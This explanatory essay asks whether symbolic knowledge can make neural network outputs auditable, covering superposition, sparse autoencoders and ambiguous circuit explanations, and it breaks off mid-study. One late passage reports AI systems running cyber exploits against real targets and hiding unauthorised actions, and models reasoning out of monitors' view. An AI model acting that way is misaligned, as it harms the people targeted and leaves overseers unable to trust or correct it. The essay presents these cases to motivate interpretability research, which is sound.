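# Can Symbolic Knowledge Make Neural Network Outputs Auditable?

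## How neural networks and symbolic systems store a fact, and what an audit asks

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic systems, which apply written rules to written statements. Researchers combine the two for several reasons, including efficiency, safety and auditing. In an audit, someone other than the builder examines where an output came from, whether it is right, and what would change it. This is hard with a neural network because it stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers, none of which can be read as a statement. A symbolic system stores its knowledge in statements that a person can read, cite and delete.

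*A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason to audit individual decisions. Standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, are used to check that a company has procedures for managing AI risk. They don't cover a model's individual decisions, which are usually what an injured party wants explained.

A small inference is enough to compare the two ways of storing knowledge. The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and Paris is in France, so the tower is in France.

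### The fact in a language model

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each one by a *weight*, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's *activation*. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations are recomputed for each input.

A language model is a network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", it turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. That vector is the start of a running state, and every layer updates the state by adding to it. A layer has two parts. Attention copies information from one position in the text to another, so that the state at the word "in" comes to carry the information that the sentence is about the Eiffel Tower. The MLP (multilayer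 perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) then does the work that most resembles looking something up. In simplified form, with x for the running state:

x_new = x + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where aᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

Each i indexes one neuron. The weights kᵢ determine which states activate it, because the product kᵢ · x is large when the state points in the same direction as kᵢ. The function f lets large positive values through and suppresses most negative ones. The weights vᵢ form a fixed vector, which the neuron adds to the state in proportion to its activation. After the last layer, the model compares the state with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. The best matches get the highest probabilities, and "Paris" should rank first.

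The model therefore stores the fact in how some of its neurons behave, not in an entry for the tower. These neurons, usually in several layers, respond to states about the Eiffel Tower and add vectors that move the state towards "Paris". In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) describes earlier work that treats the feed-forward layers as banks of factual knowledge, which researchers can edit to change what a model outputs on certain facts. The comparison with a bank is loose because the layers don't store facts separately. One fact draws on many neurons, and each of those neurons also works on other inputs.

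The third sentence of the example raises a further difficulty, because the model's answer doesn't show how the model reached it. If a user asks which country the tower is in, the model may reach "France" by way of Paris, directly because its training text put "Eiffel Tower" and "France" side by side many thousands of times, or through a combination of both routes.

### Local and distributed codes

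A simple example shows why storing knowledge in this form is attractive. Suppose a network has to represent four buildings, two in Paris and two in Rome. A *local code* gives each building its own unit, while a *distributed representation* makes each building a pattern over units that it shares with the others.

| Building | Local code (four units) | Distributed code (two units) |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1, −1 |
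| Louvre | 0, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1 |
| Colosseum | 0, 0, 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Borghese Gallery | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −1, +1 |

In the distributed code, the first unit separates France from Italy and the second separates museums from everything else. The network now learns to predict whether the people at a building's ticket desk speak French. It sees two examples, the Eiffel Tower (yes) and the Colosseum (no). All weights start at zero, and training adds the building's code to them for a "yes" example and subtracts it for a "no" example.

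With the distributed code, the weights go from (0, 0) to (1, −1) and then to (2, 0). The Louvre, which was not in the training data, scores 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2, so the network correctly predicts that it is French. The Borghese Gallery scores −2, so the network correctly predicts that it is not French. With the local code, the weights end at (1, 0, −1, 0), and both buildings score zero because what the network learns about one building does not affect its score for another. The distributed code lets the network generalise because the buildings share units.

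A distributed code also has more capacity than a local one. Twenty on-off units can represent twenty items in a local code, but they have 2²⁰ different patterns, a little over a million. Language models use continuous values and directions instead of on-off patterns, and Yang notes that a space of d dimensions has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. The superposition hypothesis is that models use this room to represent more features than they have neurons. Yang argues that requiring every direction to have one clean meaning would cut the number of concepts from exponential in d to linear.

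Both gains make the network harder to audit. The toy network now uses the weight of 2 for all four buildings, so a correction meant only for the Louvre would disturb the other three. The two units are also readable only because a person chose them. A network could instead store half the sum of the two numbers in one unit and half their difference in the other. The Louvre would then be (1, 0), the Eiffel Tower (0, 1), the Colosseum (−1, 0) and the Borghese Gallery (0, −1). The next layer can recover the country by adding the two values, so the network loses nothing. But the first unit is now positive for the Louvre and negative for the Colosseum, and no sensible label fits it.

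### The fact in a symbolic system

A symbolic system can hold the same knowledge as two triples in a knowledge graph, a store of facts in the form subject, relation, object, together with one rule:

```
(Eiffel Tower, located_in, Paris)
(Paris, located_in, France)

located_in(X, Z) :- located_in(X, Y), located_in(Y, Z)
```

The notation comes from the logic programming languages Prolog and Datalog. The sign ":-" means "if", the comma between the two conditions means "and", and X, Y and Z are variables. An inference engine, the program that applies the rules, searches the store for statements that fit the conditions. It sets X to the Eiffel Tower, Y to Paris and Z to France, and adds a third triple, (Eiffel Tower, located_in, France). It can also store a record of the rule and the two statements it used, called the triple's *provenance*.

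Suppose someone had also entered the third triple by hand from a tourist guide. Then either the first two triples together or the guide alone would be enough to support the conclusion. If an editor deletes "Paris is in France", the conclusion stands because the guide still supports it, but if the editor also deletes the guide's triple, the conclusion loses its support. The engine can work out exactly whether the conclusion still has support after each deletion.

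Yang says that the two systems compress information differently. Symbolic systems project their input onto a predefined vocabulary, and neural networks project it onto patterns they found in training. Symbolic systems generalise like algebra, so the rule above works for any three places, while neural networks interpolate between cases they have seen. Yang adds that some knowledge suits one form much better than the other. No finite list of rules settles whether two words are near-synonyms, while the syntax of a formal language is exact, and a near miss is wrong. By that measure, the Eiffel Tower's location is an easy case for symbolic systems, because locations nest neatly and few people dispute them.

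Even so, the symbolic system can use only what someone has entered. The phrase "that iron tower by the Seine" matches nothing in the store until a person or a program links it to the right entry. The engine also gives no protection against false entries, because it applies the rule to a false triple exactly as it does to a true one. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, attribute the decline of rule-based AI partly to the need to define the vocabulary and rules afresh for each task, and to how poorly the resulting systems handled messy real-world data. The Cyc project, the largest attempt to write general knowledge by hand, began in the 1980s and never reached the breadth of a language model.

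### Four questions for an auditor

When a system answers "the tower is in France," an auditor wants to know which source the answer rests on, what steps the system took from the source to the answer, whether the answer is right, and what the system would answer if someone withdrew the source.

An auditor can use the symbolic system's record to answer the questions about steps and withdrawal. The record also answers the question about sources if each triple has its own citation. Without citations, it shows which premises led to the conclusion but not where those premises came from. As for whether the answer is right, the engine can establish that the conclusion follows from the premises, but someone still has to check outside the system whether Paris is in France.

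Anyone who has the language model's weights can see every step of its computation, but the steps are arithmetic on thousands of numbers and do not divide into "looked up the city" and "looked up the country". Its sources are training texts whose effects are mixed together in the same weights. To withdraw one, a developer would have to retrain the model without it or find a way to edit the weights. Only checking whether the answer is right is as easy as it is for a symbolic system, since anyone can compare an answer with an atlas however the system produced it.

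Guo and colleagues divide auditing into three abilities, which they call verification, traceability and correction. In their terms, verification means a mathematical guarantee that some property holds for every possible input, which is much more demanding than checking one answer. Traceability covers sources and steps. Correction means changing behaviour without full retraining, which is close to the question about withdrawal.

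Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish four terms. *Interpretability* is how well a person can understand what the parts of a model represent and do. *Provenance* is the record of which sources and rules a statement came from. *Verification* shows that an output, or every possible output, meets a stated requirement. A *faithful explanation* reports what actually produced the output, not just a plausible cause.

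Each of these can be present when another is missing. Guo and colleagues describe Reluplex, a solver that works directly on a network's weights. Tools of this type can prove, for example, that a collision-avoidance system for aircraft always issues a turn command when an intruder comes within a set radius. They verify the network without anyone having to interpret it, but the computation required grows exponentially with the network's depth and width, so they can't handle large language models. The popular explanation tools LIME and SHAP give explanations that people can interpret but that may be inaccurate. According to Guo and colleagues, they fit a simpler model around a single prediction, and that model may not match what the network computed. A triple that an editor copied from a mistaken web page has flawless provenance but is false. And a chatbot may produce "France" from its weights,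 then attach a link to a real page that supports the answer but was not its source.

Faithfulness, at least, can be tested. Yang, following earlier writers, holds that an explanation should survive intervention, meaning that if an experimenter changes what the explanation cites, the output should change as the explanation implies. If the stated reason for "France" is that the tower is in Paris, replacing Paris with Rome inside the computation should change the output to "Italy".

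### Where the symbols sit in a hybrid system

Hybrid systems join a neural network to explicit symbolic knowledge or to a symbolic reasoner. Surveys classify them in various ways, and Guo and colleagues use five families. Auditors benefit most from knowing where the symbols are while the system is running, because the readable record stops wherever a network takes over. Classifying the systems by where the symbols are gives four kinds.

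**A network predicts symbols and a reasoner uses them.** Sinha and colleagues work through a standard exercise with DeepProbLog, a logic programming language in which networks supply some of the facts. The system gets images of two handwritten digits and must give their sum. A network outputs a probability for each digit, and the program combines them by the rule for addition:

P(sum = 3) = p₁(0)p₂(3) + p₁(1)p₂(2) + p₁(2)p₂(1) + p₁(3)p₂(0)

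The training examples give the sum but not the digits, and the error on the sum passes back through this formula to adjust the network. Another of their tasks is to decide whether a small synthetic picture contains a red shape above a blue circle. In Scallop, a related system built on Datalog, the rule gives the answer yes if some object i is red, some object j is a blue circle, and i is above j. When the system gets a picture wrong, an auditor can see whether the network misread a colour or the programmer wrote a bad rule.

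The auditor cannot see why the network misread the colour. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) notes that an explanation of this kind accurately reports what the symbolic part did, but leaves open how the network arrived at its symbols. Training on final answers alone can also produce reasoning shortcuts, in which the symbols come to mean something other than their labels. Yang also objects to concept bottleneck models, which predict a single layer of named concepts and then compute the answer from those. Yang argues that one readable layer is too little to locate an error in a computation of many steps, and that a chain of proof steps works better.

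Keeping a full record also takes more computing time. On the picture task, DeepProbLog, which solved its queries exactly, needed about 755 milliseconds per training example, compared with 13 for Scallop. Scallop can save work by keeping only the most probable derivations of an answer. That seems sensible for training, but it makes the record less useful for judging whether a conclusion would still hold if a fact were withdrawn, because the system may have discarded other derivations that support it.

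**A language model retrieves from a store.** In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a document collection or a knowledge graph before answering and adds the results to the model's input. This leaves a list of what the search returned. Guo and colleagues say the method provides source attribution but not verification, because the model can still ignore or contradict the retrieved text. They nonetheless rate models that draw on knowledge graphs "high" for traceability, which seems generous. They define traceability as reconstructing the causal chain behind a decision, and a list of retrieved triples doesn't provide that chain if the model was free to disregard them.

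Some designs remove part of that freedom. Guo and colleagues describe one that blocks every token that would depart from a valid path in the graph, so the model cannot state a chain of facts that the graph lacks. They report that none of the resulting reasoning paths were invented, compared with 33 per cent for an earlier method. The design guarantees that the path exists in the graph, but not that the graph is correct or that the path is relevant to the question.

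**A language model writes a formal problem for a solver.** In Logic-LM, one of the examples that Sinha and colleagues give, a language model translates a question into symbolic form, and a symbolic reasoner solves it. For the running example, the model would write the two triples, the rule and a query, and the solver would return France with a derivation. An auditor can inspect both the formal problem and the derivation. The weak point is the translation. Paris, Texas, has a smaller Eiffel Tower, and if the model writes the identifier for that city, the solver will derive by valid steps that the tower is in the United States. AlphaGeometry, a system for geometry problems, is similar. A language model suggests extra points and lines to draw, and a symbolic engine tries to complete the proof. A bad suggestion can keep the engine from finding a proof, but it cannot introduce a false step.

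**Logic shapes only the training loss.** The loss is the number that training reduces, and a developer can add a penalty to it for outputs that break a rule. Take the rule that if the tower is in Paris and Paris is in France, then the tower is in France. If the network gives these three statements probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, one simple penalty is max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1 − p₃). A network that outputs 0.9, 0.95 and 0.4 incurs a penalty of 0.45, and training pushes the third number up. After training, the network runs without the rule and leaves no more record than any other network.

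Marra and colleagues distinguish between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. A training penalty makes violations rarer but doesn't guarantee that the next output will comply, whereas an explicit layer at run time can check an output against the rule and reject or repair it. DomiKnowS, the third system that Sinha and colleagues compare, can do both, because it uses logical constraints as a training signal and can also apply them through an optimisation solver when it makes a prediction. An auditor therefore learns very little from a product's description as "neurosymbolic" and needs to know whether the system still uses symbolic rules when it produces an output.

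### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and explanation for high-risk systems. These are systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Article 12 (European Commission's edition) requires that these systems can automatically record events over their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor operation. Providers must keep the logs for at least six months under Article 19 (Mishcon de Reya's copy), and so must deployers, the organisations that use the systems, under Article 26. Article 86 (Commission's edition) covers decisions based on the output of Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental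 rights, they can demand a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026 (EUR-Lex), postponed the logging duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so that article appears to apply from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. However, the provisions that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and the text leaves unclear how the right to an explanation works in the meantime. Article 12 specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, where it must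 include the reference database and the input that led to a match. The article does not mention reasoning steps, and a time-stamped log around an ordinary neural network might well satisfy it.

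## The case that neural representations resist inspection

A time-stamped log records a network's inputs and outputs. An auditor who also wants the steps in between has to get them from the network's activations, and some researchers doubt that anyone can do this reliably for a large network. They argue that individual neurons have no single meaning, that there are too many parts to read, and that different explanations fit the same network equally well. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model could have neurons with clear meanings but too many of them to read, and even a network with two hidden neurons can have two explanations that fit it.

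### Concepts that do not line up with units

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, generalized the argument about tangled units in a 1986 chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the work that revived research on neural networks. He treated a network's state as a point in a space with one axis for each unit. Axes that run along the patterns for particular concepts can also describe the same point. In the building example, where the code stored half the sum and half the difference of two numbers, "French" and "museum" each have a direction in that space, but both directions lie at 45 degrees to the unit axes.

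If units only multiplied and added, the network's equations would have the same form whether the axes were units or concepts. Real networks also pass each unit's total through a nonlinear function. Smolensky showed that exact rules then hold only for the units, and rules about concepts become approximations. So a statement such as "the network represents France, and therefore answers yes" may describe the network well on most inputs and badly on a few.

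Because the nonlinear function acts on units one at a time, training may well give important concepts units of their own. In a language model, this applies to the neurons in the MLP layers but not to the running state, whose axes have no special role. Researchers who wanted readable parts therefore began with neurons.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recounts the early results that convinced the field that individual neurons were hard to interpret. The best-known case was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons like this, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, are called *polysemantic*. In the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model that early researchers studied most, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. Language models looked no better. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a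 small one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. Cammarata, who worked on several of these studies, now argues that the field misread the evidence. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also report that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts to the running state at once.

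If a neuron is polysemantic and responds to both cats and cars, an auditor who sees it fire can't tell which of the two the network has detected. A developer who silences the neuron to stop the network from recognising cars may also make the network worse at recognising cats.

Neurons can be polysemantic even when a network has enough of them to give each feature its own. The 45-degree code, for example, has two units for two features, yet both units are unreadable. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that neurons can become polysemantic incidentally, and adds that neurons in an untrained network may be polysemantic too. Superposition is a stronger hypothesis because it requires a layer to represent more features than it has neurons.

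### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest useful example has two units and three features. Give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two of them:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. To store a set of active features, the network adds their directions. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the state with that feature's direction and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

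| Active features | State | Dot products with w₁, w₂, w₃ | Readout after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the readout is exact because ReLU removes the interference with the other two. When features 1 and 2 are both active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, they cancel out and each reads 0.

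How well the triangle works depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others. A network that used its two units for features 1 and 2 and ignored feature 3 would have a squared error of 1 whenever feature 3 was active, or p on average. The triangle has an error of 0.5 when exactly two features are active and 3 when all three are, which averages 1.5p² + 1.5p³. This is the lower error when p is below about 0.46. At p = 0.5 the triangle is slightly worse, with 0.56 against 0.5, but at p = 0.01 its error is about 0.00015 against 0.01, or about 66 times smaller.

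Most properties of text are rare. Hardly any sentences are about the Eiffel Tower, and fewer still are about both the Eiffel Tower and the rules of cricket. Because rare features seldom occur together, a network can represent them in shared dimensions with little interference.

Features interfere with each other less in larger spaces. In 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors typically has a magnitude of about 1/64, or 0.016. If thirty other features are active at full strength, their combined interference with a given feature is typically about 0.09. The measured value is then roughly 1 for an active feature and 0 for an inactive one, so a threshold of 0.5 almost always distinguishes them.

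Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that ordinary training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them, varying how often the features were active. When features were active most of the time, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, the networks packed in extra ones, often arranged in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. Because the researchers chose the features themselves and made them sparse, the experiments didn't establish that superposition occurs in large language models.

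If language models work this way, reading units one at a time must fail. The first unit in the triangle has the value 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the other two, so it responds to all three. Rotating the axes cannot give each feature its own axis, because there are three features and only two axes.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions and only a few are active at a time, the directions may be recoverable from a large collection of the network's internal states. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that attempts this. Heap and colleagues, for instance, trained theirs on the internal states of existing models as they processed 100 million tokens of text.

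Call one such state x. The autoencoder has m *latents*, which form the items of its dictionary, and m is many times larger than the number of dimensions in x. It first computes an activation for each latent:

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · x + cⱼ)

It then tries to rebuild the state as a weighted sum of dictionary directions:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training adjusts the weights eⱼ, cⱼ, dⱼ and b to reduce this loss:

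loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared error pushes the autoencoder to rebuild the state accurately, while the sum of activations pushes it to use few latents. λ sets how much accuracy it trades for using fewer latents. Developers fix the length of each dⱼ at 1 because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the activations small and the directions long. A common variant has no penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each token. Heap and colleagues used this variant with k = 32.

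The last step is to label the latents. Researchers collect the passages on which a latent is most active and ask a person or a language model what the passages have in common. If this works, an unreadable list of 4,096 numbers becomes a short list such as "Paris, tower, tourism", with a strength for each.

### Doubts about the dictionary

The loss favours short descriptions, which need not use the same features as the model. In the triangle example, suppose feature 1 is "in France" and feature 2 is "tower". The state for both together is (0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with the three original directions can rebuild it exactly, with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. But the combined state also has length 1, so a dictionary with room for a fourth direction can include (0.5, 0.87) and rebuild the state with a penalty of λ. If French towers appear often enough in the data, training will add that direction.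 The "in France" latent will then not activate on the Eiffel Tower, and an auditor who uses it to find every case in which the model represented France will miss this one.

David Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a latent that responded to words beginning with S but not to "short", which had its own latent. Latents also split as the dictionary grows. In a 2023 Anthropic study, a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became several in a larger dictionary, each covering a different kind of base64 string. Larger dictionaries can also merge concepts. Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained one autoencoder on the directions in another's dictionary, which split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist" and "Germany".

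Splitting isn't always a fault. An atlas can show France as a whole or divided into regions, and both maps are correct. But splitting does mean that the number of features an auditor finds depends partly on a setting the auditor chose.

The dictionary also misses part of the model's running state. When researchers replace that state at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model gets worse at predicting text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread of comments on the forum LessWrong, estimated that it usually does only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The usual measure makes the damage look small because it compares the reconstruction with replacing the state by zeros. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.4 with the reconstruction and to 10 with zeros. The dictionary seems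 to preserve 95 per cent of the performance, but the 0.4 increase in loss could separate a strong model from a much weaker one. Bushnaq's figures are two years old and rest on extrapolation, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the conversion into computing power is hard to do well. Still, an auditor can't assume that the missing part has nothing to do with the answer under examination.

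Heap and colleagues tested whether good scores for the labels show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained autoencoders on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a label describing each latent from examples, then used the label to judge whether highlighted words were ones the latent responded to.

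On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance in a control that replaced every token with fresh random noise, so the test was not simply too easy. The overlap probably occurs because a random network still passes on information about which word it received. A latent that responds to one particular word is easy to describe, and the description scores well even though the network has learned nothing.

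These results count against the scores more than against the dictionaries. Heap and colleagues also measured how many words each latent responded to. In the trained models, latents became less tied to single words in later layers, as expected if those layers handle more abstract features, while in the randomised models they did not. The gap in scores between trained and randomised models was also wider for small models, and earlier researchers had found clear differences between trained and random networks in one-layer language models and in models that play chess. Heap and colleagues call the scores useful but insufficient and recommend comparing every result with a randomised model. An auditor can learn from a good score that a label matches where a latent is active, but not whether the model uses the latent.

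A more practical test is whether a dictionary helps with a real task. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported results on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A *linear probe*, one direction fitted to labelled examples, was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt that the examples didn't include. Classifiers built from a handful of latents could fit the training examples but did clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts. The team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) cites this decision in arguing that the attempt to reverse-engineer networks rests on a flawed assumption.

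DeepMind's result supports the narrower conclusion that the dictionary captured harmful intent poorly. The probe worked because harmful intent did have a usable direction in the model's activations. But probes require someone to know what to look for and collect labelled examples of it. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) also point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that finding information in a representation does not explain how the model uses it to produce an answer.

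### Too many parts to read

Qwen3-32B, an open language model of moderate size, has 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons each, about 1.6 million in all. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, a person who spent one minute on each would need more than thirteen years of full-time work to inspect them. Dictionaries leave even more to inspect. Heap and colleagues used 64 latents for every dimension of the state, or 262,144 latents at each layer they examined in the largest Pythia model.

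Explaining a network requires not only labeling its neurons but also describing how they affect one another, and 1.6 million neurons form more than a trillion pairs. Most pairs have negligible effects, but researchers still have to identify the ones that matter.

Researchers therefore use language models to interpret and label neural representations. This solves the labour problem, but the labels are hard to trust because nobody can check a million of them by hand, and the automatic scores used to check them were also high for randomised networks.

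Sawant and Krejčí describe the *universality hypothesis*, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar internal circuits. If it were false, they write, trying to understand language models would be practically doomed, since every network could have its own procedure for the same task. The extent to which the hypothesis holds determines how much of an auditor's analysis of one model still applies after the developer replaces that model.

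The claim about numbers is weakest when the auditor has a single answer to examine, because most parts of the model are inactive at any moment. With 32 active latents per token at each of 32 layers, a six-token prompt involves about 6,000 active latents. A program can rank those by their effect on the answer, and a person can read the top of the list. The numbers are a greater obstacle when the auditor wants to know what the model would do with other inputs, for example whether a rare phrase would trigger a hidden behaviour. The parts responsible for that behaviour may be inactive on every prompt the auditor has tried.

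### More than one explanation that fits

The third claim would hold even if an auditor could read every part of a network without effort. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined it on networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on Boolean functions, which take on/off inputs and return yes or no, and tried two common strategies for explaining them. The first isolates a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interprets it. The second starts from a possible algorithm and looks for activations that correspond to its variables.

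Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the network under intervention, meaning that changing an activation changed the output as the algorithm predicted, and one algorithm could match different sets of directions in the same network.

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how this can happen. It takes inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, and decides whether exactly one of them is on:

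h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂

An output above 0.5 counts as yes. If both inputs are 0, y is 0. If only one is 1, y is 1, and if both are 1, y is 2 − 2 = 0.

A logician might read h₁ as "at least one input is on" and h₂ as "both are on", so that the network outputs yes when the first holds and the second doesn't. A calculator designer might say instead that the network adds two binary digits, with h₁ as the total and h₂ as the carry. The network subtracts twice the carry from the total, which leaves the last binary digit of the sum, and outputs yes when the result is positive. An experimenter can try to decide between these readings by taking the value of either neuron on one input and inserting it while the network processes another. This gives six combinations, with h₁ at 0, 1 or 2 and h₂ at 0 or 1, and both readings correctly predict the network's output in all six.

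Yang's requirement that an explanation should survive intervention therefore does not pick out a single explanation here. The two readings lead to different predictions for some unusual inputs. If a is 2 and b is 0, the logician expects yes because only one input is on. The calculator designer expects no because an even total has 0 as its last binary digit. The network outputs 0, which is no. If a is 3 and b is 0, both expect yes, but the network outputs −1. So neither reading exactly describes what the network computes, and nobody could have discovered this from the inputs it was built for.

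The two routes from the Eiffel Tower to "France" raise the same problem at the level of circuits. If either route alone can produce the answer, a search for the smallest sufficient circuit may find only one, and the auditor may never learn about the other. A symbolic system can also have two independent grounds for a conclusion, as when the tourist guide supported what the two triples implied, but its inference engine can list both.

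The dictionary of latents that a sparse autoencoder learns also depends on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in those weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, only 30 per cent of the latents in a dictionary of 131,000 were shared between runs. Two auditors who followed the same procedure on the same model would therefore get largely different lists of latents.

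It's unclear how far the results of Méloux and colleagues apply to large models. A Boolean function of two inputs has only four cases, which rule out very few explanations, while a model that has to handle all kinds of text is much more tightly constrained. But a larger network also has many more subnetworks and directions where a second explanation could be found. The 30 per cent figure suggests that the problem doesn't disappear with size, although it concerns the choice of parts and not whole explanations of a behaviour.

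Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique. They suggest it may be enough for an explanation to predict what the network will do and let people control it, and they point to a framework that would test explanations against several complementary criteria. Prediction and control do seem to be enough for many audits. If an auditor only wants to know what the model would answer after someone corrected a fact, either of two explanations that agree on the answer will do. But a person refused credit by a bank is in a different position. Suppose one explanation attributes the refusal to income and another to postcode, and both fit everything the bank has tested. The applicant would have a much better case against the second, but the bank could choose the first without contradicting its tests.

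### What the laboratories now aim for

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats the question of how to break a network into the right parts as unsolved. Its contributors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. Since then, two of the largest teams have stopped making a complete answer their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Smith, Neel Nanda and other members of the Google DeepMind team, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now tries to solve specific safety problems directly and chooses problems where its skills give it an advantage.

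Anthropic published a similar account a year later. Its interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has turned to work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has also begun to study model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

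Lindsey's reasons come from safety work, which now requires developers to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will affect later models. Developers have mostly monitored models by reading their outputs and written reasoning, but Lindsey expects this to become less dependable as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other AI systems have also carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Explaining such incidents often requires knowing what the model was representing when it acted.

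These reasons concern urgency and don't show that decomposition failed. They even depend on people being able to read activations well enough to learn something useful, which is hard to reconcile with the verdict in AI Frontiers that years of such research had provided no insight into AI behaviour. But an investigator who asks why a model covered up a particular action can stop once the cause is clear, and may never need the complete list of parts and interactions that the team's earlier programme was meant to supply.

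## The case that neural networks can be read as they are

An investigator who wants the cause of a single action still needs parts of the network that can be interpreted. In 2026 several groups went back to individual neurons and reported that people and AI agents can understand most of them without first training a sparse autoencoder. These groups accept that a network uses many neurons for a single fact, but deny that those neurons are arbitrary mixtures of unrelated concepts.

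Neurons in most current models are slightly more complicated than the ones in the Eiffel Tower example. Each one multiplies two numbers:

aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

The first number acts as a gate. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, so the activation stays near zero when the gate is closed. When the gate is open, the neuron adds its fixed vector to the running state if the second number is positive and subtracts it if the number is negative. Cammarata calls these two signs the neuron's *poles* and counts them separately because they can have different functions.

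### The neurons behind one answer

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how many neurons it takes to account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with about 459,000 MLP neurons. The model should score "are" above "is" after "The parents", and "is" above "are" after "The parent". To test a candidate circuit, they let its neurons run normally and fixed all the others at their average activations. Then they fixed the circuit's neurons at their averages and let the others run.

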